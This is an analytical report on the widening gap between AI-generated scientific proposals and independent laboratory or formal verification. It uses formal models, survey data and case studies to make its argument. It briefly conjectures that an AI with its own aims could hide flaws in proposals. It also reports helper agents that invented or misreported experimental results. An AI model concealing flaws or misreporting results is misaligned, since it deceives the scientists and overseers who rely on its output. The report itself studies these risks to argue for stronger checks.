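# Expanding independent capacity to verify AI-generated science as an AI safety priority

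## The gap between proposing and testing, and why it is a safety question

AI systems can now propose drugs, materials, proteins and explanations of natural phenomena faster than laboratories can test them. One response is to pay for more independent testing through measurement facilities at national laboratories, automated laboratories that many groups share, and teams that repeat published experiments. The case for counting this as AI safety spending is that an untested answer from an AI may be wrong, or harmful in ways its users cannot see, so someone other than the AI's developer should check it before anyone acts on it. The case against is that faster testing may mainly speed up science, including dangerous science.

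An enzyme system announced in September 2026 illustrates the gap between proposing and testing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a DNA pattern that Claude, the company's AI model, found with only high-level direction from its scientists. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that modern gene editing is based on. According to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026), the search used around 950 agents, programs built on the model that work through a task on their own. Nobody at the company knew what the system does, and to find out, somebody has to make the enzymes and watch what they act on. By October the announcement had stirred up controversy (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

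### Terms

Generation means producing scientific proposals, whether hypotheses, designs or proofs. In the cases this report covers, an AI does most of it. A candidate is a proposal that somebody could test, such as a molecule, a material or a causal explanation.

Independent verification is a check of a claim by people and equipment outside the control of whoever produced it. "Verification" here does not include auditing AI models for safety before release or inspecting states' compliance with treaties. Anthropic built its own laboratory, where a single team does everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. A result from that laboratory would test the enzyme claim, but not independently. For a separate protein design project, the company sent its candidates to outside firms, including Adaptyv Bio.

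Verification capacity is how many claims researchers can decisively check in a given time with the available people, instruments and money. An inconclusive test uses bench time but doesn't add to that count.

Replication means testing a published claim again with new data or a new experiment. Reproduction, which takes fewer resources, means rerunning the original analysis on the original data to see whether it gives the same result. A claim based on fabricated data can pass reproduction but should fail replication.

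Characterization means measuring a sample's properties, such as its crystal structure or composition, and how it behaves. Much of it requires equipment at user facilities, which are publicly funded laboratories whose instruments outside researchers can apply to use. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments users submit remotely as software instructions.

### Why testing is slow

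Some of the delay comes from the price of instruments. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, an essay written from inside science philanthropy, says high-end electron microscopes cost tens of millions of dollars and synchrotrons, the ring-shaped machines that produce intense X-rays, cost billions. Such machines are expensive to build but add little expense for each extra user, and no single university or company would keep one busy. Few of them therefore build one, which leaves the job to public agencies and donors, and researchers have to queue for access. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) notes that many scientists already struggle to get enough time in facilities, even before any surge in AI-generated candidates.

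Skilled people are scarce in a similar way, because their skills do not transfer between fields. A team that solves crystal structures, for example, cannot test a backlog of drug candidates. Cory-Wright points out in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* that a claim in physics may need a reproducible experiment, one in biology laboratory testing and one in medicine a clinical trial, and that no universal procedure covers them all.

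Someone has to make a proposed material before anyone can measure its properties. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* had seven AI models search for insulators that conduct heat well, which chipmakers would need to stack processors and memory. All seven found new materials by computation, and the best averaged four per run, but only one candidate from all seven models had a plausible route to synthesis. The company is trying to make the materials in its own laboratory, but there are no samples to test yet.

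More money can shorten the wait for a laboratory test, but it cannot make cells divide faster. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, specialised models cut the time needed to design a new protein that binds a target from months to days or weeks of expert work. Claude speeds up this computational part further, but the laboratory test still takes weeks. Automation is of limited help. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that automated laboratories mostly handle some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, also describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative, so one decisive check can take several rounds.

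Nobody can check whether a hypothesis is correct at the moment it is proposed, so developers have a person or another language model rate it for novelty and plausibility, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). But these raters can judge an idea new and interesting when testing would show it to be neither new nor true. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) also cites work in which AI-generated ideas lost more of their apparent quality than human ones once people carried them out. Celik (2026) adds in *The Socratic PAUSE* that agreement among AI models is not independent verification. Models that learned from the same literature can share its mistakes.

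*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 scientists, has the best figures on the resulting backlog. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. These are self-reports from online panels, which may over-represent heavy AI users, and most of the researchers behind the survey work for Google or Google DeepMind. The overall direction is believable, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

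### The exception: mathematics

In mathematics, AI speeds up checking as well as proposing. Checking a proof takes no lab work, and if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. In August 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years, and Quartz reported that Lean had fully verified all ten proofs. AI now also writes much of the formal code. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can use to verify their own papers.

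OpenAI's next release strained even that arrangement. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. The model had worked through about 4,000 problems in total, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, which left roughly 400 for people to read line by line or for OpenAI to formalize later, as it has promised to do where it can.

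The first errors surfaced within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

For the papers that did, a reader still has to check which statement the code proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal proof, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more). The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and setting a, b and c to zero satisfies the equation. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed and would reject only an attempted proof. The more awkward case is a valid proof of something other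 than the advertised theorem. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and according to the post, there is no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but people had not done them all.

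Those checks require expert reading and computer time, which makes them far easier than testing the enzyme. But mathematics is short of people to absorb the results. Thang Luong, who leads a proof-writing project at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than humans can review them. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that rushing to formalize everything could do the subject lasting damage.

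### Google DeepMind's argument

Google DeepMind's July 2026 essay extends this contrast to science in general. It divides the work AI agents might do into three activities: coming up with ideas, searching a large space for the best solution, and validation, which means testing ideas against reality. Agents have made ideas and candidate solutions plentiful and easy to produce, but refutation remains "physical and institutional", so it is slow and expensive. Even AlphaEvolve, the company's agent for searching large spaces of solutions, produces only leads in a field like materials, because a promising catalyst still has to be tested in the lab. The essay concludes that the gap between proposing and testing is widening in most disciplines.

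The essay recommends that governments fund the experimental facilities they already own and open them up, for instance by renting bench space to researchers with computational predictions to test. It also recommends that they speed up automated laboratories and share them on the user-facility model, and cites early American and British funding as a start. Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and pays independent scientists to test hypotheses from Co-Scientist, its hypothesis-generating agent. Some of Co-Scientist's proposals have held up in laboratory tests.

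The company sells the systems that generate the candidates. Public money for testing would raise the value of those systems, and the essay asks policymakers for wide access to agents before it asks for any new laboratory. All ten experts interviewed for it work for Google DeepMind. None of this makes the diagnosis wrong, and Cory-Wright, an academic at Imperial College, and *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* both reach much the same one without having a hypothesis generator to sell. But the essay is about the pace of discovery and mentions misuse only in passing. Its writers worry that the bottleneck will leave good ideas untested, which is a different concern from bad ideas being accepted.

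### The safety argument, step by step

The worry about bad answers starts with the idea of an oracle AI, a system that only answers questions and leaves people to decide whether to use the answers. Such a system can affect the world only through what people do with its answers, so the restriction protects them only to the extent that they can tell good answers from bad ones. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) begins with an oracle that is always right and provides a vaccine without explaining why it works. The paper argues that people should use that vaccine. Real users have no guarantee that an AI is always right. An AI that has been accurate so far may fail in a new domain or may not pursue human ends, and checking for either problem requires a test that does not rely entirely on the AI. An oracle is therefore safer if people test its answers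 before using them. No experiment supports this conclusion, but the reasoning is hard to dispute as long as the test can detect the kind of flaw in question.

Next, testing falls behind. This is the best documented part of the argument, supported by the survey of scientists, the weeks of laboratory work behind each protein design and the unmade chip materials.

The next step in the argument is that people who are racing a competitor or facing an emergency skip the test. The evidence for this is thin, and as a general claim about AI-generated science it is conjecture. Xena's impression is that OpenAI went live in October with some formalizations unfinished, which would be an example of publishing before checking, though one with low stakes and many expert readers. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of over half a million messages from 1,819 academic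 scientists, found that they asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests. The other two thirds did not necessarily go unchecked, since a scientist can check an answer without telling the chatbot. Heidari and Mohseni concede that extreme urgency may justify putting speed ahead of understanding, but this is not evidence that anyone has done so. In medicine, regulators generally demand clinical trials before a drug goes on sale. Skipping the test is more plausible for a new material or an industrial enzyme, where the buyer often decides how much testing is enough.

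Finally, the flaws reach the world. There is some evidence that unchecked output contains honest mistakes. *When AI Does Science* (2025) audited three hypotheses in radiation biology from an autonomous AI system called Kosmos. One, about a gene that stood out clearly against randomly chosen genes, held up. Another, a 12-gene signature, had modest predictive value and was not unique. The third, which Kosmos had presented as an interesting discovery, was indistinguishable from noise. Three hypotheses are far too few to estimate an error rate. Mistakes also spread when others build on them, a process Celik calls "verification debt". OpenAI's two dependent papers fell because they built on a mistake, although this happened within a day and did little damage.

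A further concern is that a capable AI with aims of its own could conceal flaws in what it proposes. For example, it could propose a molecule that passes the obvious tests but causes harm that nobody tested for. Neither the Kosmos audit nor the withdrawn proofs involve an AI hiding anything, so this concern is also conjecture. It would still be the strongest reason to treat testing as a safety matter, since ordinary errors have always been a problem for science.

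### Two responses

If more claims arrive than the available laboratories can check, one can add checking capacity or generate fewer claims. Verification pressure is the checking work that incoming claims require, divided by the capacity to do it. Paying for instruments, staff and replication increases that capacity. Rules, quotas or pauses reduce the incoming work, but they exclude good candidates along with bad ones.

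Adding testing capacity may narrow the gap less than expected, because faster testing makes it worth generating more candidates, which then use up part of the new capacity. Faster testing also helps anyone looking for a harmful candidate that works. Whether funding for testing does more to protect people than to speed up dangerous work is therefore a question of differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

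## Formal models of what happens when claims outrun checking

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) gives a formula for verification pressure and derives what happens when it rises. In its model of peer review, claims are conference submissions and checkers are reviewers with limited time. The algebra applies equally well to candidates awaiting laboratory tests, although the numbers would differ.

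### The model

The effective cost of checking one claim is

C = c/κ

where c is the cost of the test in money or hours, and κ (kappa) is how decisive its evidence is, from just above 0 to 1. Checking a major proof can take months of expert time, so c is large, but the answer usually settles the matter and κ is close to 1. A simulation costs little to run but has a low κ if it leaves out something that matters in the real world. On this measure, a $1,000 test with a κ of 0.25 costs as much as a $4,000 test with a κ of 1. Slow, equipment-heavy work such as experimental materials research tends to have a high C.

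Verification pressure, Λ (lambda), is

Λ = RC/B

where R is the number of claims that arrive each month and B is the amount of checking, in the same units as C, that the available people and instruments can do in a month. When Λ is 1 or less, they can check everything. Above 1, they can check only a share of the claims, q:

q = min(1, 1/Λ)

People still have to judge the claims that nobody checks, and they go by what is easy to see, such as a benchmark score or a polished write-up. You and colleagues write T for a claim's true value. A proper check gives the claim a score of T. A judgement by appearances gives it T + Δ, where Δ (delta) is an error that averages zero and has nothing to do with T. The last ingredient is r, the variance of Δ divided by the variance of T. It is high when appearances mislead people a lot, or when the claims hardly differ in real value. The correlation between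 score and true value, ρ (rho), is then

ρ = (1 + (1 − q)²r)^(−1/2)

ρ is 1 when reviewers check every claim, however misleading appearances are, and drops to 1/√(1 + r) when they check none. It stays above zero because appearances still carry some information.

The square in this formula is doubtful. You et al. describe reviewers who either check a claim or don't, but they calculate the correlation for a blended score, in which every claim keeps a fraction 1 − q of its error. If reviewers fully check a fifth of the claims and judge the rest by appearances, the term should be (1 − q)r, without the square, so checking still helps, but less than the formula implies.

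The model also covers what authors do. An author puts a share e of their effort into work that would survive a careful check, and the rest into making the claim look good. The payoff is

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

where f is the reward for real work, with diminishing returns, and γ (gamma) is how well polishing pays when nobody checks. The author stops investing in truth altogether when

(1 − q)γ ≥ f′(0)

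Here f′(0) is the return on the first bit of real work. Suppose that return is 1 and γ is 1.5. When q is 0.2, the return on polishing is 1.2 and the author does no real work. Raising q to 0.4 lowers the return on polishing to 0.9, which makes some real work worthwhile. For AI-generated candidates, the "author" would be whoever tunes the generator, and they would be tempted to tune it for plausibility.

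This condition does not include r, so a field can have an excellent record and already be past the threshold. You and colleagues therefore treat prestige as a lagging indicator. They go too far in calling collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if capacity stays fixed while claims multiply. Even with no checking, authors keep doing some real work as long as γ is below f′(0). Their conclusion assumes that γ keeps growing, and the paper does not estimate γ.

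### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 claims arrive each month, each check takes one unit of work (C = 1), the laboratories can do 200 units a month, and r is 4. The last column of the table gives ρ without the doubtful square.

| | Λ | q | ρ | ρ without the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (R = 1,000, B = 200) | 5 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Twice the capacity (B = 400) | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
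| Half the claims (R = 500) | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

Doubling capacity and halving the number of claims have the same effect on ρ, because ρ depends only on their ratio, but the results differ in practice in ways ρ doesn't capture. With twice the capacity, the laboratories check 400 claims and leave 600 unchecked. With half the claims, they check 200 and leave 300 unchecked. Someone who wants discoveries should prefer the extra capacity, while someone who worries about unchecked claims in circulation has a reason to prefer fewer claims.

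Neither step achieves much. Under the original formula, a ρ of 0.8 requires q = 0.625, or 625 checks a month, more than three times the starting capacity.

Growth makes this much harder. If claims double every six months, there will be 256 times as many after four years (2⁸). Holding Λ at 5 would then take 256 times the capacity, or 51,200 checks a month. If capacity doubles only once, Λ is back where it started after six months. By the end of the fourth year, laboratories that doubled their capacity check 0.16% of claims, compared with 0.08% for those that didn't. In both cases ρ is about 0.45, close to its value with no checking.

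Halving the number of claims once also gains only six months. A lasting effect requires changing a growth rate. If claims doubled every year instead of every six months, checking capacity would need to grow 16-fold over four years. Similarly, a programme that makes each check cheaper every year is worth more than a single new building that adds the same capacity at first.

The single building still delivers 200 extra decisive answers a month for as long as somebody pays to run it. With 256,000 claims arriving, whether those answers matter depends on the laboratories' ability to pick the claims with the highest stakes.

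### What a second test adds

So far we have assumed that every check is correct. Real tests accept some false claims and reject some true ones, so a second test can be more useful than it seems.

If 50 of 1,000 candidates (5%) are true, a test with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate passes 45 true candidates and 95 false ones. A candidate that passes therefore has a 32% chance of being true. If those 140 candidates then go through a second test with the same error rates, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, it passes an average of 40.5 true candidates and 9.5 false ones. A candidate that passes both tests has an 81% chance of being true.

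The second round adds only 14% to the number of tests. Using those 140 tests on new candidates instead would find about six more true ones, along with 13 more false ones. But the second round also throws out four or five true candidates, on top of the five the first round missed.

All of this assumes that the tests' mistakes are unrelated. If both tests use the same contaminated sample or flawed protocol, the 95 false candidates that passed the first test also pass the second, and the chance that a passing candidate is true stays at 32%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the general bounds. Two checkers cannot both pass a false candidate more often than the better one does alone. Unless each tends to catch what the other misses, they both pass one at least as often as the product of their error rates. With the error rates here, those bounds are 10% and 1%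 of the false candidates.

This kind of independence is stricter than separate ownership, because a laboratory that the AI's developer does not control can still repeat the developer's mistake.

The problem is most pressing when the second checker is another AI model. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* reports a correlation of 0.25 between the errors in language models' text outputs. If the two tests in the example were that correlated, the 81% would fall to about 57%. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not remove the blind spot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a stronger correlation between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so progress in AI may not help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose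 the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

There is also some evidence that different models make mostly different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic grade the work of AI agents, and their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. Whether those figures are close to independence depends on how often each model errs. If overlap means shared errors as a share of all errors, the errors of two independent checkers would overlap by about 5% if each were wrong 10% of the time, and by about 18% if each were wrong 30% of the time.

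Adding more checkers of the same kind improves verification only up to a limit. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows formally that the errors surviving the early checks are the ones this kind of checker is worst at catching. The number of checks therefore overstates capacity, and a laboratory measurement that can fail in different ways from the model adds more than a check by another model.

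### The measurability gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem from science to the whole economy. For every task, they compare the cost of having an AI do it with the cost of having an expert check the result. The cost of doing the task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking is the expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the result is good, divided by the expert's experience. That time ranges from milliseconds for a programming error caught by a compiler to years for a venture capital investment. Their example from science is thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

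The measurability gap is

Δm = m_A − m_H

where m_A is the share of tasks that an AI can do for less than a human wage, and m_H is the share whose results people can check for less than they are willing to pay. If AI can affordably do 70% of tasks and people can affordably check 50%, the gap is 20 percentage points.

That figure can understate the danger, as Catalini and colleagues acknowledge, because AI can't yet do some of the tasks that people can check. If only 40% of tasks can be both automated and checked, then 30% are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Firms have a motive to automate those anyway, because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the harm. This gives a reason why people would skip checks, but it isn't evidence that they do.

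The gap widens from both ends in this model. More computing power pushes m_A towards 1, while m_H depends on experienced people, and AI is taking over the junior work through which people gain experience. More funding may not fix this quickly. If experts' wages rise faster than their efficiency, checking by the most experienced people becomes more expensive even though they work faster, and some of the new funding would go to higher pay for the same few experts.

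Catalini and colleagues want governments to build checking capacity by funding shared records of failures and outcomes, and simulators in which people can practise. They would also make firms liable for what their AI systems do. They write that the goal is "not to slow automation", which they consider futile given competition between firms and between nations. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini similarly told Murray that calls to restrict AI to augmenting human work are unlikely to hold. In June 2026 MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) still described the study as a working paper.

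Catalini and colleagues prefer building more capacity for checking to limiting AI, but their equations do not show that building is better. They take the growth of computing power as given, so they never compare more checking with slower growth, which would also narrow Δm. One of their formulas even caps how much AI labour firms may deploy, with a lower cap when more of the output goes unchecked. They differ from advocates of limits in their political judgement about whether limits can hold. Acemoglu and Lensman, for instance, have modelled conditions under which slower adoption is the better policy.

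### Mo's extrapolation

Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, estimates that the gap between scientific output and checking could grow by a factor of 2⁸ to 2¹⁵, or roughly 250 to 30,000, in five years. The estimate uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that the length of task an AI agent can complete half the time had doubled every seven months, and every four months in 2024–2025. At those rates, task length would double between eight and fifteen times in five years. Mo argues that checking was already behind before AI agents arrived, citing a 2015 project in which only 36% of psychology studies replicated.

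The calculation uses task length as a stand-in for output, but an agent that can handle an eight-hour task instead of a four-hour one does not necessarily produce twice as many claims. The calculation also assumes that human checking capacity stays constant for five years.

Data from ICLR, a large machine learning conference, allow a test of both assumptions in one setting. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) counts 4,833 reviewed papers for the 2023 conference and 40,458 for 2027. The count doubled about every 16 months, a rate that would multiply output by about 14 over five years. Growth in the latest year was faster, at 115%, and five years at that pace would multiply output by about 46. Both factors are far below 250.

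Checking capacity also grew. The 2027 papers had received 125,048 reviews by early November, more than six times the 2023 total. Papers outgrew reviews by only about a quarter to a third over the four years. The number of reviewers grew because the people who submit papers also review them. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes formalizing this link by having each submission name a peer who reads for it, so that the number of checkers grows with the number of submissions.

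Laboratories have no such mechanism. Submitting a thousand AI-generated materials adds no capacity to test them, so Mo's assumption is closer to the truth for physical tests. Even there, modest growth in capacity, such as doubling every two years, would cut Mo's lower figure from about 250 to about 45. The direction of the extrapolation is believable, but the range of 250 to 30,000 should not guide budgets.

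### What the models leave out

In the model of You and colleagues, a wrong claim about toxicity counts the same as a wrong claim about a benchmark. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, partly fixes this by assigning each result a value if it is right and an amount of damage if it is wrong. In Kuhle's model, readers ignore papers that are unlikely to be right, trust papers that are very likely to be right, and check those in between. Suppose a correct result is worth 1, a wrong one does damage of 2, and a check uses resources worth 0.3. Readers then check papers whose chance of being right is between 30% and 85%. If the damage rises to 10, the upper limit rises to 97%.

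As writing takes less effort and attention gets scarcer, that band shrinks from both sides until readers go by reputation alone. The upper edge is the worrying one for safety because people stop checking sources with a good record, which would include an AI developer whose candidates had worked so far. But every paper in Kuhle's model has the same value and the same potential damage, so a funder can't use it to decide which kinds of claims to test first.

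**Triage.** The model by You and colleagues assumes that reviewers pick claims at random, though they concede that real committees direct their attention. Checkers who choose well could cover most of what matters with a q of 0.2. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* proposes an optional AI gate that turns back papers that are not ready, after which twenty peers rank each remaining paper by a short summary and only the finalists get full reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that such a funnel would take about 87 working years for ICLR 2027, compared with 188 for the actual first round. Their simulations favor the design by assuming that a summary reveals a paper's quality as well as the full text does, but a summary of an untested molecule reveals much less.

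**AI-assisted checking.** AI can lower C as well as raise R. In Kuhle's model, readers check a wider range of papers only if the attention each check takes falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing. This may be happening with formal proofs. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, doubts that better AI will be enough elsewhere, because one person with a better generator can produce many more papers, while somebody has to apply a better checker to each of them. Ma proposes that authors publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions alongside the paper, so that each checker doesn't have to reconstruct it. A prototype exists. Such maps would make arguments easier to check, but not samples.

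AI summaries of the literature are riskier. Kuhle considers a question on which careful papers are right 80% of the time, while the rest copy one AI's answer. Once more than 37.5% of papers copy the AI, a summary that reports the majority view repeats the AI's mistakes.

**Calibration.** You and colleagues explain how to estimate the quantities in their model, for example by logging how long it takes to reproduce a result, but don't estimate them. The closest estimate comes from ICLR data, which Arbuzov and colleagues use to measure how much reviews of the same paper differ, relative to how much papers differ from one another. This ratio rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, so the r of 4 in the worked example is at least plausible. The ratio is not quite the same as r, because it measures scores against what reviewers have in common, and reviewers can all be wrong. From 2023 to 2025 it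 rose because papers became harder to tell apart, while reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before. This fits the idea that r grows when real differences between papers shrink.

Adding more reviews may improve selection only slightly if each review is a weak test. Using the same data, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that restoring the 2026 number of reviews per paper would take about 50 working years. In their simulation, this would raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% only from 58.5% to 60.8%. A laboratory test with a higher κ should do better, but none of these papers estimates R, C or B for a laboratory.

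## Laboratory tests of AI-generated claims, and what a test cannot show

None of the formal models includes a measured success rate for AI proposals. Measuring one requires testing proposals, and so far only a handful of groups have done that with some kind of outside check. The results are mixed, and in most cases the checkers had a tie to the people who made the claim.

### Proposals that passed

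Co-Scientist, Google's hypothesis-generating system, has some of the best-known laboratory successes. A scientist gives it a research goal in plain language, and a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0 propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in simulated debates. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes three biomedical projects. In one, Co-Scientist proposed three targets for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford tested drugs against them in organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory. Drugs for two of the three targets reduced the scarring. Peltz had also picked two targets himself, and the drugs for those did not work.

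That is encouraging, but five picks is a very small sample. If two of the five work and which two is random, both will be among the AI's three picks 30% of the time. A drug that works in an organoid can still fail in a patient.

The second project used an unpublished result. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about ten years studying a family of genetic parasites that live in bacteria, and had worked out why the same parasites turn up in so many species. The parasites use tails from different viruses, which lets them enter a wider range of hosts. When the researchers asked Co-Scientist the same question, it proposed the same explanation within two days. An unpublished answer makes a good test because the system can't look it up and nobody has to run a new experiment.

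Comparing two days with ten years overstates what the system did, though, because the ten years included the experiments that showed the explanation was right. Co-Scientist also offered other ideas, including one about how the parasites' protein shells interact with bacterial membranes. Penadés's group could spot the right explanation at once because they already knew it, but anyone else would have had to test the ideas on the list.

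In the third project, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and scientists chose which ones to test. Some inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory at concentrations that a patient could plausibly receive. Because experts filtered the list first, the successes depended on both their selection and the AI's suggestions.

Gottweis and colleagues call these tests external and independent. Neither Peltz nor Penadés works for Google, but both co-authored the paper, so they had a stake in how the results looked.

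Anthropic's protein design project separated design from testing more cleanly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Anthropic puts the usual success rate in the field at 10 to 15%, and it reported that some of Claude's best designs bound their targets several times more tightly than any published protein. The company still chose which designs to send and announced the results itself.

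### Ideas before and after the experiment

The largest comparison of AI and human ideas comes from research on language models, where experiments are run on computers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas and human experts the other 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects. Other reviewers had scored the same ideas in an earlier study, so each idea has a score from 1 to 10 from both before and after it was carried out.

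| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell further than scores for the human ideas on every measure, and those differences are statistically significant. The human ideas' final lead is not significant if each idea counts once. Counting all 181 reviews separately makes the lead significant on everything in the table except novelty, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence. *Science*'s headline, *AI hypotheses lag human ones when put to the test*, is therefore a little stronger than the data support, and it is safer to conclude that the AI's early advantage disappeared.

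One likely reason is that the ideas reviewers saw had been selected for looking original. The model had generated thousands of ideas and ranked them for originality. Si told *Science* that reviewers "can get fooled by how exciting certain words sound", when the code actually contains a known technique under a new name.

Dan Weld of the Allen Institute for AI pointed out that the study relied on a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. Newer systems may well have better ideas. But the study also found that, in most cases, an idea's score before the work correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. Among the AI's ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. Experts therefore judge untested ideas badly, and using a better model to generate the ideas does not fix that.

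Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested newer models on longer work. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two machine learning papers that were not yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

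The agents handled the engineering without trouble, running hundreds of experiments and repairing their own computing problems. They were weaker at judging what the experiments showed. One agent was supposed to find a way to detect when a model's data had shifted. It considered six approaches, dropped them all within fourteen hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that "a huge leap".

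There was no sign of dishonesty. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the coordinating agent caught all five before the final draft.

Two papers are weak evidence, because even if 78% of such agent papers deserved acceptance, two in a row would fail 5% of the time. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions themselves and co-wrote the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, which makes it less likely that the original model or the software around it caused the failure.

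### When the check is wrong

A test can also give the wrong answer. The best-known example is the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In November 2023, its developers reported that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and software identified each product from its diffraction pattern, the way it scatters X-rays.

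Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues reanalysed those patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had found no new materials. The software had often fitted the patterns badly. The predictions also assumed that each element has its own positions in the crystal, but in real materials different elements often share positions. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials with this disorder. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the work at the A-Lab, conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the laboratory's overall performance.

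A-Lab's robots made solid samples, but the characterization failed. The lab had plenty of capacity to run tests, but one system proposed the recipe, made the sample and judged the result, and the claim of new materials then passed peer review at *Nature*. Finding the problem required crystallographers who doubted the claim, but no new samples, so it counts as a reproduction in the terms used here.

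The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct answer, occurred in a test of theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, each with an answer that a computer can compare with the specialist's own. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right, but several of its correct answers were at first marked wrong. When the organisers asked the specialists about these, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions.

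That result is probably sound, but the specialists rechecked only the answers where Astra disagreed with them. If Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have had a reason to recheck it. Some specialists had used AI to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Each agent also attempted the full set only once, so a second run could give a slightly different score.

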